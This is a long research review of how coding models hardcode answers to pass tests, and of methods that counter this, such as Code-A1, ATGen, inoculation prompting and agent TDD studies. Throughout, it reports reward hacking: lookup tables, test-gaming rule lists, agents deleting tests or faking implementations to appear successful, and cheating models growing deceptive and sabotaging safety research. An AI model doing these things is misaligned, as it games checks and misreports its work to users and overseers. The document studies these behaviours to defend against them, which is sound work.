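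How well a fixed suite catches wrong code also depends on the model. Rajan asked two Claude models to write wrong fixes that would pass the tests for 49 real software problems. The models saw the tests that the fix had to pass and part of the correct fix. On 22.4% of the problems, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a program that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. The figures were 8.2% and 21.8% when counting only differences on inputs that the problem report mentioned. Hidden tests would have made this harder, but the stronger model succeeded more often against the same tests. The Qwen Team concludes more generally that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve.

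A broad hidden suite can therefore catch a table of stored answers, as later tests would, if its expected outputs are correct. It is a weaker substitute for later tests when the code follows a wrong rule, because the test writers have to guess the mistake in advance.

### Training on constants that the prompt asks for

In TDD, a programmer may return a constant, knowing that the permission is temporary. In the episodes described so far, the prompt asks for a working function, so a model that returns a constant is rewarded for something nobody requested. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) changed the request and left the constant in place, using supervised learning from examples.

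Researchers trained Qwen-2-7B, a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, on simple Python problems. Each prompt contained a problem description and one test. In the main experiment, every example solution passed that test by hardcoding a value. The researchers then gave the model new problems and checked its code against the visible test and two hidden ones. They counted a solution as correct if it passed all three, and as reward hacking if it passed only the visible one.

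For the comparison, they added an instruction to each training prompt and left the solutions unchanged. One version told the model that its code should "only work on the provided test case". They removed the instruction before testing the model on new problems.

The model trained with such an instruction hardcoded less and wrote more correct solutions than the model trained without one. With two of the four instructions, it wrote more correct solutions than before training, although every example it had learned from was hardcoded. The researchers think it still learned useful things from those examples, such as correct Python syntax and how to respond to a request. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, worked much less well, so the benefit didn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

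The instruction probably matters because it accounts for the constant. Without the instruction, the model learns from the examples to give a stored answer when asked for a function, whereas with it, the model learns to give a stored answer when asked for one, which has little bearing on other requests. None of the examples replaces the constant with general code, as a TDD programmer would, so the permission alone made the difference.

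The method has limits. A different model, Qwen 2.5, hardcoded more than the comparison model when a prompt explicitly asked it to. Preliminary results suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Developers also have to know about the unwanted behaviour beforehand to ask for it.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own examples, so an instruction to hardcode could lead it to produce more lookup tables and fewer general programs, leaving less good code to reward. Wichers and colleagues suggest letting the model answer the normal prompt and adding the instruction only for the update, but they didn't test this. Rogero reports that Anthropic has used a form of the technique in reinforcement learning, by telling models during training that reward hacking was acceptable. Anthropic had found that models that learned to cheat also became more deceptive and more likely to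 sabotage safety research. The permission limited this spread from cheating to other behaviours, which is a different benefit from reducing the cheating itself.

The unwanted behaviour may also remain under certain prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a related experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while instructing it to be a malicious, evil assistant. Earlier work had found that training with this instruction reduced bad behaviour in standard tests. In the new experiment, the model still misbehaved under several other instructions, including a harmless one.

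## Code-A1 and ATGen: training with tests written after the code

Developers of a fixed test suite have to guess which mistakes a model will make. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from Zhejiang University, instead uses a second model that reads each program before writing tests for it. The method trains both models together with opposing rewards. The code model gets a higher reward when its programs pass the tests, and the test model gets a higher reward when they fail. ATGen, an earlier method from October 2025, trains only a test model.

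### How Code-A1 scores a program

Both models start as copies of the same Qwen2.5-Coder model and train on 9,688 hard questions from a collection called KodCode. Each question gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. The researchers also have a reference solution for each one. Training handles a question as follows:

1. The code model writes eight candidate programs.
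2. The test model receives the question and one candidate, and writes five tests aimed at that candidate. It does this eight times per candidate, so each program faces up to 40 new tests.
3. Software runs each test's input through the reference solution. It discards tests that cause an error or repeat an earlier one in the same set of five. If the test model predicted the wrong answer, the software substitutes the reference solution's answer and keeps the test.
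4. The software runs each candidate against its own new tests and against any stored tests for the question.
5. The pass rates determine the rewards, and GRPO updates both models.

The stored tests are ones that earlier candidates for the same question failed. Wang and colleagues call this store the Mistake Book, and the software removes a test once candidates have passed it often enough.

A program's reward is the average of two pass rates, one on the stored tests (P_old) and one on the new tests (P_new). If there are no stored tests, the reward is just P_new. The test model's reward also depends on V, the share of its five tests that were valid as written:

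```
0.5 × V + 0.5 × (P_old - P_new + 1) / 2
```

With no stored tests, the second term becomes 0.5 × (1 - P_new). The test model therefore gets the highest reward for correct tests that the program fails. Training became unstable without V in the reward, and the test model wrote trivial tests when V was the only reward.

The two roles need separate models because a single model could increase its total reward by writing easy tests for its own programs.

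### A hardcoded factorial in Code-A1

Suppose a question asks for the factorial of any whole number from 1 upwards and gives the answers for 1, 2 and 3 as examples. One of the eight candidates stores them:

```
def factorial(n):
    return {1: 1, 2: 2, 3: 6}[n]
```

The test model reads this table and might write these five tests:

| Test as written | What the software does with it | Result for the hardcoded program |
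|---|---|---|
| `factorial(4) == 24` | Keeps it | Fails |
| `factorial(3) == 6` | Keeps it | Passes |
| `factorial(6) == 720` | Keeps it | Fails |
| `factorial(7) == 5400` | Corrects the answer to 5040 | Fails |
| `factorial(4) == 24` | Discards it as a repeat | None |

The program passes one of the four remaining tests. If it does equally well on the other seven sets of tests and there are no stored tests yet, its reward is 0.25. The test model gets 0.675 for this set because three of its five tests were valid as written and the program failed three of the four that remained. A correct recursive program passes every test in the range and gets 1, whereas hardcoded and general programs got the same reward in the earlier eight-attempt example.

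The three failed tests go into the Mistake Book. Training goes through the collection three times, so the question returns about 37 steps later. Suppose the code model then writes a program with a longer table, with answers for 1 to 6. The program passes two of the three stored tests but fails the one for 7. If the test model then writes tests for the factorials of 8 to 12, the program fails all five, and its reward is the average of 2/3 and 0, or 1/3.

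In the next TDD cycle, a programmer would read the failing test and edit the program. The obstructive developer in F# for Fun and Profit's story added another special case each time. The code model can't add `4: 24` to its table this way, because its program is already finished when the test arrives, and the software scores and discards the program without showing the model the test.

This closes the loophole that defeated the tester in that story. But as with a fixed suite, training can't favour a general program until one appears among the candidates. If all eight candidates are tables, the longer ones will tend to pass more of the stored tests, so training will favour longer tables.

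Each candidate is also run on different new tests. A hardcoded program can still get a reward of 1 if the test model happens to generate only inputs that the program has hardcoded. The Mistake Book makes this less likely because every candidate for a question is run on the same stored tests.

### Results for the code model

Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes and tested them on three collections of Python problems. The table gives the average percentage of programs that were correct:

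| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Fixed tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| One model in both roles | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

In the version where one model wrote both the programs and the tests, it wrote the tests from the question alone so that it couldn't tailor easy tests to its own programs.

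Code-A1 did best at every size, but its lead over fixed tests was only 0.35 to 1.01 percentage points, and the results include no range across repeated runs. The fixed tests may also have been a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues describe them as human-annotated, but *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists KodCode among methods that use language models to generate problems, tests and reference solutions together.

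When the test model received only the question and not the candidate's code, the smallest code model's average fell from 56.95 to 55.00, below the result with the original fixed tests. Writing new tests throughout training mattered less, since a fixed suite taken from the finished test model still gave 56.75. Most of the improvement over the original tests therefore came from better tests, which a fixed suite could also provide.

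The paper's main example is an ordinary bug in a program meant to find every set of three numbers in a list that add up to a target, without listing the same set twice. The program passed all eight original tests even though it didn't handle duplicates properly. After training, the test model wrote a test with the list `-2, 1, 1, 1, 1` and a target of 0, for which the only correct answer is -2, 1, 1.

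A test writer can find the fault in that program only by understanding it or by luck. Tests aimed at the code should therefore help more with wrong rules like this one than with lookup tables, which fail on nearly any new input.

### ATGen trains the test writer

In *ATGEN*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) address a different problem: a test-writing model trained on a fixed set of faulty programs learns to catch only the kinds of bug in that set. They train a Qwen2.5 model to write tests and keep supplying it with programs whose bugs its tests don't yet catch. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writes these programs, and its weights stay fixed.

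The researchers used 3,000 problems from two collections of programming tasks, and had GPT-4o-mini write faulty programs for them. This gave 16,822 pairs of a problem and a faulty program for training, and 911 for evaluation. In each episode, the test model receives one pair and writes a single test, consisting of an input and the expected output. Its reward has three equally weighted parts:

- The expected output matches the reference solution's.
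- The faulty program fails the test. This part counts only if the expected output is right.
- The answer follows the required format.

In the version that worked best with the larger model, the software replaces a program in the training data only after the test model has written a test that exposes a bug in it. GPT-4o-mini then writes more programs from the problem description alone, and the software looks for a replacement that passes the test model's latest test but fails at least one test in a trusted, human-written suite.

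This is Seemann's Devil's Advocate technique, but with wrong code that comes from sampling instead of being written deliberately. Li and colleagues also tried prompting for subtly wrong programs, giving the example of an addition program that returns `a + b` if `a` is below 5 and 0 otherwise. Test models trained on such programs caught about 3.5 percentage points fewer bugs, probably because the faults were unlike those in real attempts.

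| Test writer | Tests with the right answer | Tests that were right and exposed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.16% | 23.38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 26.56% | 14.37% |
| Trained on fixed faulty programs | 71.56% | 34.02% |
| Trained with replacement programs | 74.42% | 36.99% |

Reinforcement learning on the fixed programs accounted for nearly all the improvement, and replacing the programs added about three points. New programs were also hard to find. The researchers found a suitable one 17.1% of the time with up to 10 attempts each, and 23.7% of the time with 30 attempts.

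ATGen's training loop doesn't teach any model to write programs, so it can't reduce hardcoding by itself. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues used tests written by the finished test model to reward a small code model during training. This code model solved more problems than code models trained with tests from an untrained Qwen model or from UTGen, an earlier test writer trained on examples.

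### Other ways to train both roles

Other researchers have also trained code writing and test writing together. *RM -RF* (2026) describes a method called UTRL that, like Code-A1, uses two models with opposing goals. More often, one model writes both the code and the tests, and trusted tests check its work. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards programs for passing trusted tests and counts those that pass all of them as correct. It penalises a newly written test that fails a correct program while letting incorrect ones through.

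This avoids the need for a reference solution, but it is a poor defence against hardcoding. A hardcoded table that passes every trusted test counts as correct, so a new test that exposes it can be penalised. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) has the same weakness, because it also measures correctness by the share of trusted tests a program passes.

Some methods use the candidate programs to identify bad tests. *ACE* (2026) has one model alternate between writing programs and writing difficult inputs, and removes any test that every candidate fails because the input is probably invalid. This is reasonable if the candidates make different mistakes. But if they all look up answers in a table of the same three factorials, they all fail `factorial(4)`, and the method discards a valid test that would have exposed the hardcoding.

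### When the later test is wrong

Code-A1 avoids that problem by relying on a reference solution. It couldn't easily do without one, because even its largest trained test model gave the right answer in only about 37% of its tests on a separate benchmark. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that needing a reference solution rules out tasks with no known correct program. Their method also handles only single Python functions and tests that compare a result with an expected value.

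A test can be invalid even when a reference solution supplies its expected output. Suppose the test model writes a test that calls `factorial(-1)`, although the task covers only positive whole numbers. A reference solution that multiplies in a loop may return 1, because the loop never runs, while Beck's recursive function keeps calling itself until the computer stops it. Code-A1's software would accept the test, since the reference solution ran without an error. The recursive program would then lose reward despite being correct, and the test model would gain some. Fixed suites also contain invalid tests, but training on a fixed suite doesn't reward a model for finding more.

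Zhang and colleagues add a program that checks whether each input obeys the problem's rules, but they report that some invalid tests and unreliable reference solutions still get through. *HarnessLLM* (2025) gives a test writer full reward only if the reference solution passes and the faulty program fails. This requirement blocks arbitrary wrong answers but not a case like `factorial(-1)`.

Li and colleagues measured a related conflict between choosing obscure inputs and predicting the correct output. When they rewarded the test model for any input that broke the faulty program, even if the predicted output was wrong, the share of inputs that did so rose from about 47% to 62.56%. But the share of tests with the correct output fell from 65.64% to 44.67%, and the share that both had the correct output and broke the program stayed at about 30%. Code-A1's reward is more lenient toward wrong predictions,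 because Code-A1 corrects the output and keeps the test. With no stored tests, five tests with wrong predictions whose inputs all break the program give the test model a reward of 0.5, the same as five correct tests that the program passes.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Chuyifei Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence on how often tests reject good code. Zhang trained small models on 250 short Python tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a machine-generated set of about 105. In the main experiment, 2,821 programs earned a reward from the original tests but failed the larger set. An audit confirmed that 47.57% of them were wrong (95% confidence interval 36.4% to 60.5%). Many of the others had failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs or a different but reasonable convention.

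*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of larger tasks based on real software problems. Of the tasks the researchers judged, 55% had a test that rejected correct fixes. Models trained on the audited tasks outscored models trained on the originals by 2.4 and 2.7 points on two other benchmarks.

### The cost of writing tests during training

For each question, Code-A1's test model writes 64 sets of tests for eight programs, and the researchers use only eight of the sets to update it. If every set contains five usable tests, the software runs 320 tests on the reference solution and 320 on the candidate programs, not counting any stored tests. A fixed suite of eight tests would need 64 runs.

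A less compute-intensive approach is to write the tests after seeing some programs but before training starts. In *EvolveCoder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had eight models write 64 programs for each problem. Another model then wrote tests that those programs might fail, or that would distinguish between programs with similar results. After three rounds, the average number of tests per problem had risen from 10.76 to 35.04, and the chance that a randomly chosen program passed all of them had fallen from 43.80% to 31.22%. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with these tests raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.2 points.

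The model in training again faces a fixed test suite, and the tests target other models' mistakes. The method also drops any test that fewer than 10% of the sample programs pass. If 60 of the 64 programs took the same shortcut, a test that caught all 60 would be removed, because at most four programs could pass it.

Better tests don't necessarily make a model much better at programming either. In Chuyifei Zhang's experiment, which Rajan cited, the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but training with the larger set of tests gave a lead of only 0.20 points on new problems after 400 steps. A search of the wrongly rewarded programs found no sign of deliberate cheating, so most were the kind of mistakes the model had already been making. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

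### Whether later tests reduce hardcoding

Neither Code-A1 nor ATGen measured hardcoding. Code-A1's gains in accuracy could come from fewer lookup tables, fewer ordinary bugs or both, and the paper's example suggests ordinary bugs. Telling these apart would require examining the programs. *X-Coder* (2026) reports such a check on 700 programs from a model trained with a different reinforcement learning method. Of these, 56 hardcoded the sample inputs and outputs from the problem, and four more returned a constant or a similar guess. Of those 60 programs, 59 failed every hidden test, and the other also contained a correct general algorithm.

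The clearest evidence that a different check can prevent stored answers comes from logic puzzles. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that told them apart. A good rule might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. This is equivalent to a hardcoded solution, and it passed a check that used the same trains.

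The researchers' second check renames every train and car but keeps their colours and other properties. The rule about red cars still works, but a list containing `train0` fails because no train has that name any more. The check is similar to the addition test with arbitrary inputs, since the model can't know the new names when it writes its answer.

They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3, for about 500 steps each, with a maximum reward of 10. One copy was rewarded by the ordinary check and the other by the renaming check. The first copy's answers scored equally well on both checks for about 250 steps, but the gap between the scores then grew to about 3.5 points by the end. The second copy's gap stayed near zero throughout.

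This directly shows that the choice of check can cause or prevent the shortcut, though only for one small model and one kind of puzzle. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) uses the same idea to evaluate finished coding agents. The official tests for some of its tasks are public, so the benchmark also includes altered versions whose expected outputs the agents have never seen.

In both cases the researchers anticipated the shortcut and built the check in advance. Code-A1 adds tests during training, but for every program, whether or not anyone has noticed hardcoding. The Qwen Team noticed overfitting to visible tests. Besides the penalty for shortcuts, *The Verification Horizon* describes filtering out badly specified problems, but it doesn't describe adding new tests for the programs the team had flagged.

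## Coding agents told to work test-first

A programmer using a coding agent can't change its training but can tell it to follow the TDD cycle. The agent then writes both the tests and the code, and decides when the test list is empty. It can add a test after seeing its code, which a fixed test suite doesn't allow, but nobody else checks whether that test is good.

An agent told to do TDD may not actually do it. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes the instruction from the practice. An agent may write its tests first without ever seeing them fail, or edit its code repeatedly without refactoring it.

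### Böckeler's comparison

In *TDD inside the agent loop*, Birgitta Böckeler (2026) compared agents with and without TDD instructions. She studied the case where the agent runs the whole TDD cycle alone because she thinks it is by far the most common. Programmers can also write the tests themselves, or review each failing test before the agent writes code.

She used three tasks with unusual rules, so that the model couldn't just repeat a familiar program. The small task was to check medical appointment codes and report which rule a bad code broke. The medium task was to turn rows of raw data into a text report in four stages. The large task was a loyalty scheme in which customers earn points at different rates and spend them.

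Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the programs. Each of the five batches had two programs written with TDD instructions and two written without them. Every agent had to reach 80% code coverage, so the agents without TDD instructions wrote tests too. One batch included two more agents that wrote their tests first but didn't work in small steps. Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the programs and their tests without knowing how the agents had worked.

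| Batch | Ranking, best first | Mutation scores without TDD | Mutation scores with TDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No TDD, no TDD, TDD, TDD | 89.6%, 92.3% | 93.6%, 93.2% |
| Medium, round 1 | No TDD, no TDD, TDD, TDD | 84.2%, 89.6% | 81.0%, 77.3% |
| Medium, round 2 | No TDD, test-first, no TDD, TDD, test-first, TDD | Not given | Not given |
| Medium, round 3 | TDD, no TDD, no TDD, TDD | 84.2%, 89.6% | 90.2%, 81.1% |
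| Larger | No TDD, TDD, TDD, no TDD | 86.9%, 89.4% | 85.6%, 85.2% |

Neither approach had consistently higher mutation scores. On the small task, the TDD agents scored slightly higher with about 20 tests each than the other agents did with about 60. In the first medium round, the TDD agents again wrote fewer tests but scored lower.

The TDD agents also used 8.5 times as many tokens (the units in which models read and write text) as the others on the small task, 3 times as many on the medium task and 4.9 times as many on the larger one. These totals probably overstate the extra cost, because they count the whole conversation again at every turn, and rereading stored text is cheap.

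Böckeler warns that her sample is very small, that she left the meaning of "quality" almost entirely to Opus, and that no agent followed TDD perfectly. The five batches included ten programs written with TDD but only six written without it, because the three medium rounds used the same two non-TDD programs.

Those repeated programs also show how unreliable the judge was. Opus ranked the program with 75 tests above the one with 107 in the first round, but below it in the next two. It found no correctness bugs in the 75-test program in the first round, but in the third it reported that the program crashed on `NaN` and `Infinity`.

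Böckeler concludes that there was no clear difference between the approaches, and the data don't support a stronger conclusion. She also wonders whether TDD makes an agent's designs worse, but a few rankings by an inconsistent judge aren't enough evidence to tell.

### Agents that write ahead of the test

The agents in these runs were told to write only enough code to pass the current test, but they often wrote more because they had the full description of the task. Hardcoding, the opposite behavior, was not the usual problem. Beck permits a programmer to write the general code at once when it is obvious, so writing ahead isn't necessarily a mistake. However, the next test may then pass immediately, and a test that has never failed might be unable to fail.

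Writing the test first didn't guarantee an independent check either. Some tests ran the program's own code to produce the expected answer, then checked the program against it. This is close to a mistake Beck lists in *Canon TDD*, copying the computed value into the test. In another TDD run, the program added a headcount to a dollar total, and one of the agent's tests required the wrong total. Böckeler argues that a failing test is useful only if somebody checks why it failed, and an agent working alone may not.

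After ranking the programs, Opus reviewed the session records, this time with information about which agents had used TDD. It found that the other agents had planned the data structures and unusual cases before writing any code. The TDD agents tended to keep whatever structure had suited the first test, and they left out behaviour they hadn't written a test for. For example, both TDD programs in the second medium round crashed on malformed input. Böckeler treats this explanation as a hypothesis. It fits the results, but Opus also produced the rankings being explained.

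For the third medium round, she changed the instructions to put more emphasis on design and refactoring. Of the two resulting programs, one ranked first and the other last. The agents refactored more often, but sometimes decided that a single large module was good enough when Opus thought it clearly needed splitting.

A colleague she consulted, Ivett Ördög, suspects the cause is the training data, which contains many descriptions paired with finished functions but few examples of TDD done step by step. If so, an agent following TDD instructions has to work against what it has learned.

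### An agent that strengthens its tests

A more favourable result comes from Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TDD-Agent*. Their agent fills in one missing function in an existing project, as follows:

1. It reads the surrounding code and writes a set of tests for the function.
2. It writes the function and runs the tests.
3. If a test fails, the software asks the agent to work out whether the code or the tests are at fault. The agent may change either.
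4. If every test passes, the software asks whether the tests cover all the expected behaviour and whether the code still has faults. The agent can then add tests, change the code or finish.

The agent can repeat this for up to ten rounds. Step 4 partly serves the purpose of Beck's test list, because the agent looks for missed cases once the tests pass. The method differs from TDD in that the agent writes a whole set of tests at the start, which Beck advises against, and has no separate refactoring phase.

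The researchers removed 455 functions from eight Python projects and had agents rewrite them. They then checked each function with the project's own tests, which the agents couldn't see. The main comparison was with mini-SWE-agent, a general coding agent that works through a command line.

| Method | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tools, no tests or revision | 68.35% | 73.63% | 52.97% |
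| mini-SWE-agent | 61.31% | 84.18% | 52.97% |
| TDD-Agent, up to 5 rounds | 77.36% | 88.13% | 58.46% |
| TDD-Agent, up to 10 rounds | 78.24% | 90.77% | 59.34% |

TDD-Agent did best with all three models, and with ten rounds it read only 3% to 34% more text than mini-SWE-agent. With GPT-5-mini, though, much of the lead did not come from tests, since the version that wrote none already beat mini-SWE-agent by seven points.

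Yu and colleagues also tested versions of their method that wrote no tests but reviewed their code, that couldn't change their tests after writing them, or that stopped after one attempt. The full method beat the best of these by about six points with GPT-5-mini, nine with DeepSeek and two with Qwen. In a separate experiment on 224 programming puzzles, asking a model to write some tests before its code, without running them, raised its score by only 0.6 to 1.7 points.

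The request to strengthen the tests helped most when the agent acted on it. DeepSeek rarely stopped the first time its tests passed, and improved the most over the ten rounds. Qwen sometimes stopped while its own tests were still failing.

Most of the remaining failures were functions that passed the agent's tests but failed the project's. Some of the agent's tests were correct but too weak to expose the fault, while others required a wrong answer. An agent that misunderstands what a function should do can make the same mistake in the tests and the code, and further rounds may only bring the two into closer agreement.

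### Why the two results differ

The studies compare different things. All of Böckeler's agents wrote tests, so she mainly compared the order and size of their steps. TDD-Agent's gains came mostly from running tests and revising both the tests and the code, which an agent could also do if it wrote the code first. The results are therefore compatible with the experiments by Pančur and colleagues, which found no benefit from writing tests first when programmers worked in steps of similar size.

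The tasks also differ in how much design they require. Böckeler's agents started with nothing and had to decide how to divide up the program. TDD-Agent fills a gap in a project that already has a structure, so a poor first test can't lead it into a poor overall design. It also writes its tests together, which makes it less like her TDD agents than like her two test-first agents, which came second and fifth out of six.

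Finally, the measures differ, so an agent could do well on one and badly on the other. The projects' hidden tests check whether a function works, while Opus judged design, code and tests together.

### Having software check that a test fails first

A larger study included a strict TDD prompt, but its results don't show whether the prompt helped. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, gave Qwen3-Coder-30B 500 real problems from public software projects, with eight sets of instructions. The TDD instructions allowed new code only in response to a failing test. The agent was told to confirm that the test failed for the right reason, to "resist premature generalization" and then to add a failing assertion for each unusual case.

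At least one of the eight attempts was correct for 305 of the 500 problems, or 61.0%. Mohsin and colleagues don't report how many problems the TDD attempts solved. A user couldn't get the combined result in practice, because picking out the correct attempt requires the hidden tests.

They also had the agent check its own work. After it submitted a fix, a second prompt told it to assume the fix was wrong. The prompt ruled out special-casing the input in the problem report and warned against taking the expected answer from the current code. The agent reviewed each fix up to three times, but 78% to 85% of these reviews changed no code. The prompt described the shortcut accurately but didn't lead to better fixes. This procedure solved 184 problems even with repeated attempts, whereas a simpler one solved 189 with a single attempt.

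A mechanical check worked better. The software ran the agent's test twice, once on the fixed code and once with the fix removed. If the test passed both times, it couldn't detect the original problem, so the software gave the fix no credit and stopped trying fixes in that part of the code. This enforces the red phase of TDD, but after the agent has written the fix.

A search using this check solved 264 problems, compared with 234 for eight ordinary attempts, and used about half as many steps. Without the second run on the original code, the same search solved only 237, so most of the improvement depended on confirming that the test could fail. However, running the test twice can't rule out a hardcoded answer, and neither can the Qwen Team's similar check on its training tests.

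Mohsin and colleagues then trained the model to write better tests. The same model wrote both the fix and its test, whereas Code-A1 uses a separate model to write tests. Most of the reinforcement learning reward depended on whether the fix was correct, and a smaller part depended on whether the test rejected wrong versions of the fix. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote many of these wrong versions.

Before training, the model's typical test contained no assertions, so it could fail only if the program crashed. After training, it contained 11. On 270 problems kept out of training, the share that the model solved on its first attempt rose from 31.9% to 35.2% after it learned from recorded examples, and then to 43.0% after reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning rewarded only correct fixes, the share reached 39.6%, so also rewarding good tests helped the model write better code. Its tests remained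 unreliable, however, and only 41.7% of the fixes that passed them were correct.

Software can also control the whole cycle. In *TDD Governance for Multi-Agent Code Generation via Prompt Engineering* (Hasanli, Kotilainen and colleagues, 2026), models only propose changes, and a separate program applies or rejects them. The program blocks new code until a test has failed, allows three repair attempts, and undoes any refactoring that breaks a test. It also forbids changes to tests during refactoring.

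This design would prevent several of the lapses Böckeler saw. But it requires the smallest change that passes the test, which may well be returning a constant. Whether the constant stays would still depend on which tests the model planned next.

### Deleted tests and faked code

Beck uses coding agents, which he calls "genies", and has had trouble stopping them from deleting tests so that the rest would pass, according to The Pixel Pioneers' *TDD, AI agents and coding with Kent Beck* (2025). He still considers TDD a "superpower" for working with them, because agents often break working code and tests can reveal it.

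In *Genie Wants to Leap*, Beck describes one situation that leads to such shortcuts. When an agent restructures a large program, for example by generalizing a data structure, small changes can accumulate until the agent can no longer get everything working. It may then delete tests or fake an implementation to appear successful. Beck recommends keeping the old and new versions side by side and testing at every step, so that the program never depends on one large change.

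Martin escaped a similar dead end in his word wrap exercise by choosing an easier test. An agent that can edit the tests could change them instead, which *Canon TDD* warns against. TDD-Agent also carries this risk because it may change its tests after a failure. Yu and colleagues found that dropping a valid test, or changing correct code to suit an incorrect test, accounted for 3% to 8% of its failures. However, their agent had written those tests itself and had no older suite to damage.

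Beck describes his own experience and doesn't say how often these things happen. In a small experiment in *Taming the Genie*, he asked a model to build a data structure for editing long texts, with and without the instruction to code like Kent Beck. With the instruction, the model chose better names and wrote small, separate tests instead of one long script, but the program's design changed only when he named the pattern he wanted and asked for small, specialised classes.

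He gives no figures, but the result is consistent with Böckeler's experience. An instruction can change how an agent tests without giving it the judgement Beck used when he turned `return 2` into a factorial function.

### When new requirements do arrive

Beck and Dietrich argued that programmers remove special cases because the next requirement makes them a nuisance. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check whether agents do the same. It has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages. At each stage, the agent receives new requirements and must extend its earlier code without seeing the tests or its previous conversation.

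One problem is to write a tool that searches source code. The first stage covers only Python. The second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent will have to rewrite much of the tool later if it builds Python's rules into every part instead of keeping each language's rules separate.

None of the 15 models completed all the stages of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test, including those from earlier stages, at 14.8% of the 196 stages. It passed all the new tests at 28.1% of stages. The newest models in the study were GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so these rates may understate what current agents can do.

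To measure whether the code's structure was getting worse, the researchers used cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with each branch. They gave each function a weight and calculated how much of the total weight lay in functions with a CC above 10:

```
weight  = CC × √(lines of code)
erosion = weight of functions with CC above 10 / weight of all functions
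```

Erosion increased during 77% of the runs. The average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 at the first stage to 23.7 at the last. The share of redundant or duplicated lines rose in 75.5% of the runs, mainly because the agents duplicated code.

Opus 4.7's solution to a problem called "forge" shows how this happens. Its main function began with 38 lines and used a standard Python tool to read the user's options. By the eighth stage, the function had 240 lines and handled seven options by hand. Each option had two branches, one for the form `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`:

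```
if tok == "--role":
    role = argv[i + 1]; i += 2
elif tok.startswith("--role="):
    role = tok[len("--role="):]; i += 1
```

The same pair appeared seven times, with only the names changed. Jeffries replaced the repeated branches in his polynomial code with a loop, but Opus 4.7 never wrote a shared function for its options, even though the pattern was much easier to see than in Jeffries's code.

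These agents tended to add special cases when new requirements arrived, but the special cases weren't hardcoded answers. Each branch handled any value the user might enter. The benchmark measures complexity and duplication, not stored outputs. An agent can write general code for each feature and still fail to generalise across features. SpecBench found a related weakness in agents whose features worked separately but not together.

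Human programmers let code deteriorate too. Orlanski and colleagues examined the histories of 473 public Python projects and found that erosion had increased in 53% of those they could compare. The average erosion was 0.34 in the human projects and 0.68 in the agents' programs. The comparison is rough, because many of the human projects were large and mature, while the agents were building small programs from scratch.

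### Instructions about structure

Orlanski and colleagues also tested whether better instructions would help. One prompt listed habits to avoid, including long chains of `if` and `else`. Another told the agent to plan, write the simple solution first, make sure it was correct, and then refactor, which is close to the green and refactor phases of TDD. Each cell below gives the average erosion, followed by the share of stages at which every test passed:

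| Model | Plain prompt | Habits to avoid | Plan, then refactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64, 11.2% | 0.42, 11.2% | 0.55, 8.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51, 10.7% | 0.28, 9.2% | 0.39, 9.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49, 14.8% | 0.21, 9.2% | 0.29, 8.2% |

Both prompts produced better-structured code from the first stage, but in most cases the structure then deteriorated about as fast as before. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved between the first stage and the last when it was given the list of habits to avoid. None of the prompts increased the share of stages passed.

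The benchmark offers little evidence that tidier code pays off later, although it still might. A program's erosion had practically no correlation with its pass rate at the next stage (-0.018) and only a weak correlation with the cost of that stage (0.167). Program length was a better predictor of both.

This weakens Beck and Dietrich's argument, because an agent can add branches quickly and may get through the next stage almost as well. But the problems have at most eight stages, so the disadvantage could grow in a project that lasts for years. Beck (2025) warns in *Sustainable Augmented Development* that progress slows and finally stops when agents add features without cleaning up.

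### Advice for people who use agents

Böckeler no longer tells her agents to write tests first, and she never asked them for full TDD in her own work. She prefers to check the results. She uses mutation testing to find weak tests, and suggests static analysis (using software to examine code without running it) and regular reviews to decide when the code needs refactoring.

She has also tried "approved scenarios", a method Ördög recommends. A tool shows a person what the program does in a set of situations, and the person checks each result and saves it as the expected answer. If the program's behaviour later changes, the person has to approve the new result. The agent can still hardcode the expected answers, but it can't change them without the person's approval. The person can also add a situation after seeing the program, which provides the independent later test that an agent working alone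 lacks.

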